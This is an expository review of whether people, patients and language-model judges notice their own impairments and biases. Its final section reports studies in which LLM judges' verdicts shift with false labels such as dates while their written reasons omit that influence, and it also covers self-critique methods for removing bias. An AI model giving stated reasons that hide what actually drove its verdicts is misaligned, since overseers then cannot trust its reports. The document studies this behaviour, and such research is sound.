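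One likely reason for the difference between the two experiments is that people know when they have stayed up all night, whereas Garrisson's drivers had to judge from how they felt. Belief alone can change such judgments. In *The Influence of Alcohol on Rumination and Metacognitions in Major Depressive Disorder*, 20 of 22 people with depression who received a placebo believed that it contained alcohol. The placebo group estimated its blood alcohol at 0.02% after drinking and 0.04% by the end of the experiment, when the true figure was zero. So a drinker who correctly says he is impaired may be inferring it from how many drinks he has had rather than detecting the impairment. This inference can be just as useful in practice, and he doesn't have to use the impaired faculty to assess itself.

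### Thin air

The philosophers' pilot had to decide whether to trust a calculation she had made at an altitude where hypoxia was likely. In 1919 the physiologist J. S. Haldane and the mountaineer Alexander Kellas tested a similar problem on themselves. They sat in a steel chamber while an assistant lowered the pressure to 320 millimetres of mercury, roughly that at 6,700 metres, and stayed there for more than an hour. Whenever the assistant asked about the pressure, Haldane insisted on keeping it at 320. As the air returned to normal, he picked up a mirror to check the colour of his lips and spent some time looking at the back of it. Haldane was an expert on oxygen shortage and had designed the experiment, but his knowledge of the danger did not make him notice his own impairment.

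People sometimes recognise their own hypoxia. Gary Cable (2003) reviewed 27 incidents in Australian military aircraft, involving 29 aircrew, and found that about three-quarters of the aircrew had recognised their own symptoms. Air forces train crews to do this by letting them experience hypoxia under supervision, so that each person learns their own first symptoms, such as tingling or a feeling of warmth. The figure probably overstates how well the training works, because a mild episode that nobody recognised would never have been reported.

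Nelson, Dunlosky and colleagues (1990) asked climbers on Everest general-knowledge questions. When the climbers couldn't recall an answer, they estimated how likely they were to recognise it in a list. At extreme altitude they recalled as much as before but were less confident of recognising the answers they couldn't recall, so their confidence fell more than their measured memory did. Unlike Haldane, they had time to acclimatise.

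Neither Cable's review nor Haldane's experiment tested whether people could say how much worse they were performing. The aircrew follow a rule to go onto oxygen as soon as they recognise a symptom, so they don't need to estimate how much worse their arithmetic has become.

### People who lack the skill

Sleep loss, alcohol and altitude impair people who could previously judge well. A learned grader that overrates long answers has usually done so since training, which makes it more like a person who never learned to judge well.

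In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave Cornell University students tests of humour, logic and grammar, and asked them to estimate how they compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Those in the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that poor performers both make errors and fail to notice them, because the knowledge needed to write a grammatical sentence is also needed to recognise one.

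Two of their follow-up experiments tested this explanation. In the first, they brought back the best and worst performers on the grammar test a few weeks later and had them grade five other students' answers. The worst performers graded less accurately, and seeing better work did not lower their opinion of their own. The best performers had overestimated everybody else, and they raised their opinion of their own work after seeing the other answers. In the second, students took a logic test, and half of them then received a short lesson in solving that kind of problem. The worst performers who had received the lesson could now see their mistakes. When they looked back at their answers, they cut their estimate from about five correct out of ten to about one, which was close to the truth.

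### How much of the pattern is noise

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller (2002) objected that much of this pattern would appear even if everyone had equally good insight, because test scores partly reflect luck and most people rate themselves above average.

Suppose half of a class has a true skill of 40 and the other half 60. On each test, luck adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. Each student knows their own skill exactly but adds 5 points out of vanity when estimating it.

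| Score on the first test | Average self-estimate | Overestimate | Average score on a second test | Overestimate on the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 5 |
| 50 | 55 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 70 | 65 | −5 | 60 | 5 |

On the first test, the lowest scorers seem to overestimate themselves the most and the highest scorers seem modest, although all of them have equal insight into their ability and the same tendency to overestimate it. The lowest scorers were unlucky as well as less skilled, and their self-estimates didn't account for the bad luck. On a second test, where luck is independent of the first, every group overestimates its score by the same 5 points.

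The same artefact can affect alcohol experiments. Köchling and colleagues subtract each drinker's guess from the measured level and plot the difference against the measured level. A breath reading that is too high by chance raises both the difference and the measured level, which makes it look as if drunker people underestimate more. This is less of a problem for the breathalyser data, because the slope there uses each user's average over many readings.

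Kruger and Dunning replied that correcting for luck left most of the overestimation in their own data. Joyce Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) reached the same conclusion and also found that offering up to $100 for an accurate estimate did not make the estimates more accurate. But a second test removes only the luck in the scores. If everyone has only a vague idea of how they compare with others, their estimates will still bunch together. For example, if everyone guessed 65 plus 0.3 times their true percentile minus 50, the bottom quarter, with an average percentile of 12.5, would guess about 54, and the top quarter, at 87.5, would guess about 76. Although everyone follows the same rule, the bottom quarter would overestimate by about 41 points and the top quarter would underestimate by about 11, and further tests would not change this.

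Supporting the double burden therefore requires evidence that poor performers' self-estimates contain less information than those of good performers. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) looked for this in the intelligence scores and self-ratings of 929 people. If less able people had poorer insight, their self-ratings should scatter more widely, or rise less steeply with actual ability, than those of abler people. Gignac and Zajenkowski found essentially neither. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021), however, found a difference in large samples tested on grammar and logic. They modelled how a reasonable person would estimate a total score from a sense of which answers were right, and the model fitted best when low scorers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

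Task difficulty also matters. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman (2006) found that on hard tasks, where everyone tends to guess low about their own rank, the best performers can be the furthest off.

These findings support a smaller effect than the popular claim that incompetent people are uniquely confident. Most people know little about how they rank against others, and poor performers look worst partly because a high guess is further from the truth for them. Poor performers do seem to be worse at spotting their own errors in some tasks, most plausibly those, such as grammar and grading, where doing the task and checking it draw on the same knowledge.

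### Seeing bias in other people

People may also know about a bias and still deny having it. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) described several common biases to students at Stanford University, who on average rated themselves less susceptible than other people. In a second experiment, students compared themselves with their peers on desirable and undesirable traits, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that people tend to overrate themselves in this way, and asked how accurate their own ratings had been. Among those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

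Some of them may have been right, since roughly half of any group is better than average on a given trait. The pattern shows that some people must be wrong but not which ones, as with the logical alarm for disagreeing graders.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) attribute the blind spot to people judging others by their actions but themselves by introspection, which misses most biases because they operate unconsciously. Volunteers who first read an article explaining how much of thinking is unconscious no longer claimed to be less biased than others. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot.

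An experiment by Katherine Hansen and colleagues (2014) comes close to the situation of a judge. Participants rated the quality of paintings, some after looking at the artist's name, which was either famous or unknown. Those who looked at the names agreed that this was a biased way of judging and could say in which direction it would shift their ratings. They did rate paintings with famous names more favourably, but still described their ratings as objective.

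### What helps people notice

A sudden change is easier to notice because people have a recent memory of performing normally. Someone who has been up all night can compare today with yesterday. Someone on the tenth of fourteen short nights also performed badly yesterday, so they learn little from the comparison. This would explain why sleepiness ratings flatten while lapses accumulate, although Van Dongen's team did not test what the volunteers remembered of their normal state. People who have never performed well have no such memory, nor do patients whose brain injury has damaged the function they would use for the comparison.

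People may also rate themselves lower after a sleepless night because tasks feel harder. This sense of effort can mislead in either direction. Sundelin and colleagues cite night-shift nurses who thought they had done worse on a reaction test when their speed had hardly changed, whereas coffee made Lowrie and Brownlow's sleep-deprived drivers feel less tired but did not remove their impairment. Limited attention can also keep people from noticing that they are impaired. Garrisson and colleagues describe earlier work in which drinkers with 0.08% to 0.09% alcohol in their blood recognised that they were driving badly, but not when they had to do a second task at the same time.

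Familiarity with alcohol may also weaken the cue. *The eyes have it* tested how well older adults could follow a moving target with their eyes after drinking. The correlation between felt and measured impairment was 0.45 among those without an alcohol use disorder and 0.20 among those with one, and the latter could have been chance. Heavier drinkers also felt less impaired by the same drink.

Feedback can replace a missing memory or feeling, but how well it works depends on its form. Users of the breathalyser app saw the true figure after every guess, but their guesses were still too low on average. Kruger and Dunning's weakest students learned nothing about themselves from reading better answers, because they couldn't tell that the answers were better. Pronin's students dismissed a general warning as applying to other people. The logic lesson worked because it gave students a method for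 checking each answer, and hypoxia training gives aircrew a specific sign to look for and a fixed response to it.

A grader whose bias comes from training was never unbiased, so it has no change in its own judgment to detect. The lesson and the hypoxia drill are therefore the most promising methods to adapt, because both rely on a check that is easier than the original task. For a grader, such checks could include counting the words in an answer, or comparing a verdict with the one it gave when the answers were in the other order. Warning a judge that judges favour long answers is less promising, because it resembles what Pronin told her students.

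## Clinical cases of unnoticed deficits

A stroke can paralyse one side of the body within minutes. Some patients with a paralysed arm say they can move it, and may claim to have just clapped their hands, even though a sudden impairment should be the easiest kind to notice. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition anosognosia in 1914. Doctors now use the word for unawareness of any deficit that follows brain injury, including blindness and memory loss.

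### How doctors measure unawareness

A widely used scale from 1986 rates patients' unawareness of their paralysis from 0 to 3, based on their answers to an examiner. Patients who mention the paralysis when asked a general question about their health score 0, and those who mention it only when asked about their limbs score 1. Those who admit it only after the examiner demonstrates it score 2, and those who never admit it score 3.

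These answers are an imperfect guide. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) points out that a patient who knows about the paralysis may complain first of pain, and one who has been through the interview several times may learn which answers the doctor expects. Spoken interviews also work badly for patients whose stroke damaged their language. The VATA-m test therefore uses drawings of twelve actions that need both hands or both legs. The patient and a carer each rate how well the patient could do each action, and the gap between their ratings measures the patient's unawareness. On this test, 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of anosognosia, which doctors had traditionally linked to the right hemisphere.

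Beccherle and colleagues report that between 15% and 54.1% of patients with right-hemisphere damage are unaware of their paralysis, depending on the method. The proportion also falls over time. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes a series of 58 patients with right-hemisphere damage, of whom 38% were unaware after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Most patients therefore become aware of the paralysis eventually, regardless of treatment.

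### Why patients don't notice

When a person decides to lift an arm, the motor system predicts the sensations the movement will produce and compares them with those that arrive. One explanation of anosognosia is that this comparison fails, so the patient experiences the predicted movement and doesn't notice that the arm didn't move. *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010) reaches roughly this conclusion.

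Besharati and colleagues review two experiments that support it. In one, patients looked at a realistic false hand. When the hand stayed still, they were more likely to see it move if they had meant to move it themselves than if they had expected someone else to move it. In the other, three blindfolded patients drew lines with the healthy hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed one. The lines came out oval, which suggests that the intention to draw circles was intact.

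Brain scans also suggest damaged monitoring, but studies differ on where the damage is. One team found that unaware patients had more damage in areas that plan and monitor movement. Another found a difference only in the insula, a region associated with bodily feelings. The series of 58 patients may explain these different findings, because insula damage was associated with unawareness at three days and premotor damage with unawareness that lasted.

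A failed comparison explains why the arm seems to move, but not why a patient still believes in it after a week of failing to get dressed. A further explanation is that the patient gives too much weight to old beliefs and too little to new evidence. Suppose a patient rates the arm's strength at 10 before the stroke and then sees a failed attempt that indicates 0. If the old belief has weight w and each failure has weight v, the estimate after n failures is

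10w / (w + nv).

With w = 1 and v = 9, a single failure brings the estimate down to 1. With the weights reversed, the estimate is still 9 after one failure and takes nine failures to fall to 5. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (2021) tested this kind of account with a task in which 26 stroke patients had to revise beliefs about their movements. The explanations are compatible, and Beccherle and colleagues report general agreement that anosognosia comes from damage to a network of brain areas.

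### Knowing without saying so

*Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (2025) describes patients who deny being paralysed but avoid tasks that require the paralysed limb, as if they knew about the paralysis. Besharati and colleagues cite two studies that looked for this implicit awareness in patients who deny their paralysis. One found it in six of seven patients and the other in five of twelve. The proportions aren't comparable, because one study used a verbal test and the other a behavioural one.

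Reaction times provide weaker evidence. According to *Implicit Selective Attention*, patients who denied their paralysis responded more slowly than healthy people when distracting words were about paralysis, but not when the words were neutral. This shows that the words caught the patients' attention, which could happen without the patients knowing that their own arm was paralysed.

In another test, 73 people with brain damage looked at pairs of drawings. One drawing in each pair showed a task that takes one hand, such as combing one's hair, and the other showed a task that takes two, such as folding paper. The patients were as good as healthy people at judging how difficult the tasks are in general. But when asked which task they themselves would now find easier, 31% gave distorted answers. So people can know what a task demands and still fail to apply that knowledge to themselves.

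### Recognising the deficit from outside

Patients may be more willing to admit a deficit if the question is about someone else. In one interview, the examiner asks how well he himself could tie a knot if he were in the patient's present state. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) compared 17 patients with anosognosia and 17 stroke patients without it. Those with anosognosia were more aware of their own paralysis when they considered it from a third-person perspective.

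The evidence is less clear on whether patients with anosognosia can recognise paralysis in another person. In the same study, they judged another patient's abilities somewhat less accurately than the comparison group did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scientific American's *Mind Over Body* reports a 1996 experiment with three paralysed women in their late seventies, in which some patients who were unaware of their own paralysis could not perceive it in others either. Looking at someone else would not help these patients, because the damage seems to affect how they judge paralysis in anyone.

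Other people can also supply a conclusion that the patient can't reach alone. Besharati and colleagues quote a patient, ED, who wasn't sure she had had a stroke but reasoned that she must have, because the doctors said so and they were the experts.

### Four patients who watched themselves on film

Besharati and colleagues retell the case of LM, a 76-year-old woman with severe paralysis of her left side. She said she could walk and clap, and she had false memories of washing and dressing herself. Her doctors filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and played her 90 seconds of the film. She immediately said she had not been realistic and that the film had changed her mind. She was still aware of her paralysis a month later, when her depression score was above average.

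Patients like LM usually stay unaware of their paralysis even when someone moves the paralysed arm into view, so seeing a motionless arm can't fully explain the film's effect. The film also showed LM from outside, as she would see another person. And she wasn't trying to move while she watched, so no predicted movement competed with what she saw. We can't tell from this case whether one or both of these differences explain the effect.

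*Another perspective on anosognosia* (2014) describes two more patients, whose first sessions took place 15 and 89 days after the stroke, according to *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer’s Disease*. Both immediately became more aware, but the improvement didn't automatically extend to everything they could no longer do. *Knowing and not knowing* (Allum, Whittaker and Green, 2025) reports that video had an equally dramatic effect on the fourth patient, DT, a man in his fifties, but his unawareness later returned.

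The four cases show that a person whose brain is still damaged can sometimes recognise a deficit after receiving information in a different form. They can't show how often this works, partly because doctors are less likely to publish a film session that achieved nothing. Some patients may also have improved without treatment, since the share of unaware patients in the series of 58 more than halved between the third day and the end of the first week. LM changed so quickly that coincidence is unlikely in her case, but it is harder to rule out for improvements that took several sessions.

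In a study of 40 patients with schizophrenia, 21 watched themselves on video and 19 watched an actor with the same symptoms. Insight improved in both groups, with no clear difference between them, so the study does not show that patients have to see themselves to gain insight. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia* (2026), an editorial, summarises a systematic review of treatments for unawareness of paralysis. In that review, self-observation and practice in correcting errors led to lasting improvement more consistently than treatments aimed at patients' inattention to one side of space.

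### Blind patients who say they can see

A person with Anton syndrome is completely blind and doesn't know it. The usual cause is damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied being blind and gave invented accounts of her surroundings. The syndrome can still develop in someone who noticed an earlier loss of sight. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* (Yew and colleagues, 2014) describes a man who hadn't denied losing most of his sight after his first strokes, but developed the syndrome after another stroke five years later.

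Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024) explain such cases in *When visual metacognition fails* by breaking noticing into steps. A person has to form an expectation of what normal vision would be like, compare it with what he experiences, and conclude from any mismatch that something is wrong with his eyesight. If imagination fills in for the missing vision, he finds no mismatch. If the injury also damaged the brain areas that produce the expectation, he has nothing to compare his experience with. In either case he goes on believing that he can see.

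The theory predicts that a partial loss is easier to notice than a complete one, because the remaining vision helps form the expectation. Several patients discovered they were blind only as their sight began to return. One man who had lost all colour vision described coloured objects as greyish and blamed the lighting. He became aware of the problem as his colour vision recovered over two months. These cases fit the theory, but the brain areas needed for monitoring could have recovered at the same time as those needed for sight.

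Partial vision loss can also go unnoticed. Between 19% and 88% of patients who lose half their visual field are unaware of the loss, depending on the study, though they often accept it once a vision test demonstrates it. Among 153 people with a disease that damages the centre of the retina, 56% didn't know they had blind areas. Michel and colleagues also cite a figure that half of people with the most common form of glaucoma don't know they have it, but some of them may not have lost much sight yet.

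### People born with a colour deficiency

Inherited colour deficiency differs from these cases because the person has never seen colours normally. *A Global Perspective of Color Vision Deficiency* (Almustanyir, 2025) reports that red-green deficiency affects up to 8% of men of northern European descent, and that many people don't learn of their deficiency until adolescence or adulthood. In *Congenital Colour Vision Deficiency among Patients Attending Outpatient Department of Ophthalmology*, eight of the 14 people with a deficiency hadn't known about it, and nine reported no difficulty telling colours apart. The sample is tiny, and the researchers classed six of the 14 as totally colour-blind, a surprising number for such a rare condition.

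People with a colour vision deficiency can name many colours correctly because they know what colour things are. The man who saw only greys said he knew that spinach was green.

The chemist John Dalton gave the first well-known account of color blindness in 1794. Two years earlier, he had been surprised to notice that a pink geranium, which looked sky-blue to him by day, looked red by candlelight. When he asked other people, his brother saw the same change but his friends saw hardly any, which showed him that his eyes were unusual.

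John Dalton wrongly thought that his colour blindness was caused by blue fluid in his eyes. He asked for them to be examined after his death, and the fluid turned out to be clear. In 1995, DNA from his preserved eye tissue showed that he had lacked one of the three light-sensitive pigments of normal colour vision. He had discovered the deficit and described its effects, but he could not tell from his own experience what caused it.

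### The yellowing lens

The lens of the eye yellows with age and absorbs more blue light. At 400 nanometres, at the violet end of the spectrum, an infant's lens may let through 25 times as much light as a 70-year-old's, according to *Adjusting to a sudden "aging" of the lens* (Tregillus, Werner and Webster, 2016). Yet old and young people choose nearly the same light as white, because the visual system compensates for the change.

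In *Long-term renormalization of chromatic mechanisms following cataract surgery*, Delahunt, Webster and colleagues (2004) measured this compensation in four patients aged 63 to 84. The patients adjusted a patch on a screen until it looked white, both before and after surgeons replaced a yellowed lens with an artificial one. After surgery they chose a much yellower light, because their visual systems were still correcting for the lens that had been removed. Their settings took about three months to stabilise and never quite returned to their pre-surgery values. One patient had had surgery on her other eye eight months earlier. That eye's settings stayed stable throughout, which suggests that each eye adapts separately.

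Tregillus and colleagues did the reverse by giving young adults yellow glasses to wear eight hours a day for five days. By the end of the day, six wearers tested in a dark room had compensated for about half of the yellow shift. When they took the glasses off, white looked almost normal at once, and the compensation didn't build up from day to day. This quick adjustment seems to differ from the months-long one after surgery.

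Here the visual system corrects a distortion that the patient never notices. If it does so by treating the average of the incoming light as neutral, it would adjust to a yellow lens and yellow surroundings in the same way. The correction is also incomplete. Before surgery, Delahunt's patients often had trouble distinguishing shades that differed in blueness or yellowness, and their ability to do so generally returned to normal within a day of the operation. Testing whether they could tell shades apart could therefore reveal a deficit that barely affected what they called white.

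### How far the pattern holds

Most of these people learned of a deficit through something other than everyday use of the affected ability, such as a vision test, a film, a friend's description or a change of light. This is partly due to how researchers choose cases, since a patient who realises at once that he has gone blind does not become a case of Anton syndrome. Studies that test everyone with a given loss are more informative. In such studies of half-field blindness, between 12% and 81% of patients were aware of the loss.

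Some cases don't fit this pattern. *Impact of Cataract on Color Vision and Contrast Sensitivity* (2026) reports that people with cataracts often complain of muted blues and a yellowish cast, so people sometimes do notice slow changes. The blind patients who became aware of their loss as their sight returned discovered it through vision itself. A sudden change helped Dalton, but it doesn't help a stroke patient whose injury also damages the ability to compare before and after.

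Outside evidence can also fail to convince someone that they have a deficit. A patient who scores 3 on the anosognosia scale still denies the paralysis after an examiner has demonstrated it. Someone with inherited colour deficiency can understand that he failed a test, because the condition doesn't impair that understanding. A grader biased since training can learn of its bias from a test in the same way only if the bias doesn't affect how it interprets the result.

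## Experiments on whether language-model judges notice their biases

Researchers can check whether a language-model judge notices its biases by reading the reasons it gives for a verdict, or by asking it directly whether something distorted the verdict. They can then compare what it wrote with the result of a perturbation test, which changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict and checks whether the verdict changes.

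### Labels that change verdicts

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on 100 pairs of factual explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short creative texts. Below each pair they added two false statements, for example one dating the first answer to 2025 and one dating the second to 1950. They then swapped the dates and ran the judge again without changing the answers or their order. Other statements gave the supposed education, age, gender or ethnicity of an answer's author, or attributed the answer to a person or a machine. The judge had to choose an answer and briefly explain why it was better. The sampling temperature was zero, so random variation is unlikely to explain any change in the verdicts.

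The paper defines its verdict shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables report a net figure. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, reports that with dates on factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when the label was 2025 and in 42% when it was 1950, a net shift of 30 points. Because flips in opposite directions cancel out, the dates changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts.

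In each of those pairs the dates decided the outcome both times, so a complete explanation would have mentioned them both times. GPT-4o should therefore have mentioned the dates in at least 30% of its reasons, but it never did. The results for five of the judges were:

| Judge | Shift, factual (points) | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift, creative (points) | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
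| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on creative writing, at 71 points, and never mentioned the dates either.

Qwen3 mentioned the dates in most of the reasons it gave on factual questions but in hardly any on creative writing, although the dates affected its verdicts there almost as much. A judge that acknowledges a bias on one task may therefore not acknowledge it on another. One possible explanation is that age is an acceptable reason to give for distrusting a factual answer but an odd one for disliking a story.

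Judges also mention labels that have little or no effect on their verdicts. On factual questions, Qwen3 referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and Gemma 3 in 25%, but swapping those labels moved their verdicts by only 3 and 0 points, respectively. Someone reading only the written reasons would have suspected these two judges of racial bias and missed GPT-4o's bias about dates.

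### What a missing acknowledgement can show

These results don't prove that the judges were unaware of the labels' influence. The prompt asked why the chosen answer was better and told the judge to consider correctness and clarity. A date doesn't make an answer better, so a judge could have noticed the date's effect without mentioning it. Some stroke patients mention their paralysis only when a doctor asks about their limbs, and nobody asked these judges whether the dates had influenced them.

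Relying on a date is also sometimes sensible. A medical explanation from 1950 is more likely to be outdated than one from 2025, and the judge had no way to know that the labels were false. In such cases the verdict may be reasonable even if the judge's explanation of it is incomplete. This defence is much weaker when the judge is grading creative writing.

The models are also old, since GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024 and several generations have followed. *The Silent Judge* included the somewhat newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never mentioned a label, though its verdicts shifted less in response to dates, by 16 points on factual answers and 4 on creative writing. That paper shares its method and researchers with the later one, so it isn't independent confirmation. The experiments show that a judge's stated reasons can omit an influence on its verdicts, but they don't measure how often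 this happens with the judges of late 2026.

### Reasons for choosing between equals

Another way to test a judge's reasons is to have it compare two texts that say the same thing. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary. They attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then each picked the better summary and explained the choice in two to four sentences.

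The judges could call a tie, but in this plain format they almost never did, even without labels, so they were explaining preferences between summaries with the same content. When the researchers swapped the labels and then revealed the correct ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries stayed the same. Part of this may be compliance, since a judge could take the new labels as a hint that its first verdict was wrong.

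The study also claims that labels led judges to rewrite their explanations even when their verdicts stayed the same, but the evidence is doubtful. The study reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. Under the paper's formula, a value above 0.5 means the two texts point in opposing directions, which is implausible for two comments on the same pair of summaries. It also gives no confidence intervals.

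Their comparison of judging formats is more useful here. They padded one summary with redundant text and measured how many more verdicts went to it:

| Format | Verdicts gained by the padded summary (points) | Ties when no labels were shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a short reason | 4 to 11 | almost none |
| Assessment by four criteria, then a verdict | 9 to 14 | 71% to 84% |
| Quoted evidence that the judge can't change later, then scores, then a verdict | 0 to 2 | 82% to 94% |

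Reasoning through criteria before the verdict made the judges more vulnerable to padding, perhaps because extra text offers something to praise under "completeness". Collecting quotations first nearly removed the effect of padding. Ties can't fully explain this difference. A judge that usually calls a tie has few verdicts that padding could change, but the criteria format also produced many ties. The quotation format limited how much the bias could affect the verdict, without the judge recognising that it had a bias.

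### Asking a judge to check itself

In the experiments so far, nobody told the judges to look for a bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, did so in two ways. A bias-aware prompt warns the judge before it reads the answers, for instance that a longer answer with more steps isn't necessarily more correct. Self-debiasing takes place afterwards, in three steps:

1. The judge gives a verdict under an ordinary prompt.
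2. The same model, acting as a critic, sees the question, the answers, the verdict and a description of one bias. It reasons about whether that bias affected the verdict and concludes "Yes" or "No".
3. The judge reads this analysis and decides again.

The team tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, with 500 items for each. Four sets of items came from earlier work and tested the effects of position, length, claims that most people prefer an answer, and cheerful wording. The team built three new sets in which the wrong answer had fabricated citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting, while the right answer was plain or hesitant. They scored position bias by whether the judge chose the same answer in both orders, and the other six biases by how often it chose the correct answer.

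Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position bias, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Gemma had the largest gain, with its accuracy on length bias rising from 76.4% to 91.6%. Some of the other gains were too small to mean much, such as Opus's rise from 99.0% to 99.4% on confident phrasing, a difference of two answers in 500.

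The advance warning was less reliable. It improved 13 combinations, left one unchanged and worsened seven, including formatting for all three models. On length, it moved Opus from 94.0% to 95.2%, gpt-oss from 95.0% to 94.4% and Gemma from 76.4% to 75.4%. Zheng and colleagues had included a similar instruction in their original judging prompt. These figures suggest that telling a judge to ignore length has very little effect, whereas asking it to recheck a particular verdict with length in mind removed most of the errors for Opus and Gemma.

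### When nobody names the bias

These tests told the critic which bias to look for. To find out how much that hint contributed, Yin's team ran two more versions with Opus. In one, the critic received descriptions of all seven biases but was not told which applied. The other asked only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the verdict. For length bias, accuracy was 0.940 without a critic, 0.948 with the general question, 0.978 with the list and 0.986 with the bias named.

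Converting the accuracies for the six biases with correct answers into numbers of verdicts makes the versions easier to compare. Negative numbers mean that errors increased:

| Bias | Errors in 500 verdicts | Net errors removed, bias named | Net errors removed, list of seven | Net errors removed, general question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 | 23 | 19 | 4 |
| Claimed majority opinion | 23 | 10 | −5 | 0 |
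| Cheerful wording | 68 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Fabricated authority | 106 | 28 | 28 | 10 |
| Confident phrasing | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Formatting | 12 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 244 | 84 | 60 | 33 |

Over the six biases in the table, a critique that named the bias removed 84 errors, about one in three. A general critique, which left the judge to discover what was wrong with its verdicts, removed 33, about one in seven. Yin and colleagues conclude that the general critique is nearly as effective, which is true for cheerful wording and position but not for the six biases together. For position, consistency rose from 87.4% to 93.2% with the general critique and to 92.6% with the bias named.

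Opus was much better at identifying length and authority bias when given the list of seven than when asked the general question. So it could often recognize the relevant bias by name, but was less likely to name it unprompted.

### A critic that saw the fake citation

Opus made the most errors, 106, when faced with fabricated authority. Self-debiasing corrected 28 of them, and the advance warning corrected 62. The warning must also have made about three correct verdicts wrong, since the number of correct verdicts rose by only 59.

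In one example, the question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The correct answer says, hesitantly, that there is no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The wrong answer cites the 1998 paper as having documented a link. Opus chose the wrong answer. As critic, Opus then noted that the journal had retracted the paper, that the research was fraudulent and that it had confirmed no link. Yet it concluded that the verdict was unbiased, because the wrong answer responded more directly to the question and the judge had probably chosen it for relevance.

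According to the paper, most of the failures on authority followed this pattern. The critic had the fact that should have reversed the verdict, but its task was to decide why the judge had made its choice. It couldn't tell from a single verdict, since a judge swayed by citations and a judge looking for relevance would have chosen the same answer. It was also instructed to find bias only on clear, specific evidence and to answer "No" in ambiguous cases. A critic instructed to report any false claim in the winning answer might have done better.

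The advance warning avoids this problem because the judge discounts every citation, so it doesn't have to detect whether a citation has biased it.

Self-debiasing also involves less introspection than its name suggests. The critic sees which answer the judge chose but not how it chose. Opus reviewed its verdicts in much the same way when the researchers described them as another model's, and accuracy after the second decision changed by at most 0.8 percentage points for any of the seven biases.

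### What the test items leave open

In the three new sets, the embellished answer is always the wrong one. A judge that always picked the answer without citations would score 100% on the authority set, despite having replaced one bias with its opposite. The sets contain no correct answers with good citations, so they can't show whether the warning makes a judge distrust those too. A developer would need to know this before using the warning in practice.

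The new sets also consist of factual and mathematical questions with clear answers. On a mathematical question, a judge can check its verdict by redoing the calculation, which doesn't depend on how impressive the answers look. It has no such check when comparing two stories, and Yin's team acknowledge that their findings may not transfer to tasks of that kind.

The second look might therefore have helped only because the judge solved the problem again, not because it considered its bias. The results on length suggest that this isn't the full explanation. The general question also gave Opus a second look but removed only 4 of the 30 errors, while naming length removed 23, so the hint evidently helped in some way that rereading alone didn't.

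### A separately trained detector

Yin's team compared self-debiasing with using RBD-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to critique biases involving position, length, majority claims and cheerful wording. RBD-8B served as the critic in the second step, and the original judge still made the final decision.

The detector improved all three judges on three of the four biases it was trained on. On length, gpt-oss scored 97.2% with the detector and 95.8% with self-debiasing. On the fourth trained bias, position, the detector made every judge less consistent, and Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. On the three biases it wasn't trained on, it worsened results in five of nine cases, which the paper presents as a failure to generalise. But it improved every judge on one of those three, fabricated authority. Given that improvement and the decline on position,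 whether a bias appeared in training doesn't fully explain where the detector failed.

In theory, a separate critic has the advantage of not sharing the judge's errors. In this comparison, something else usually outweighed that advantage, quite possibly the detector's small size. The team note that a version trained on the new biases would probably do better. Someone would first have to identify those biases and collect examples of them.

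### How researchers measure self-preference

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote itself, is hard to measure because engineers can't change who wrote an answer while keeping the text the same. The effect of padding or a false date is easier to measure, since engineers can add either to an answer and then remove it.

A judge that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two possibilities with human ratings. In simplified form, their model is

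judge's score = β × human score + γ,

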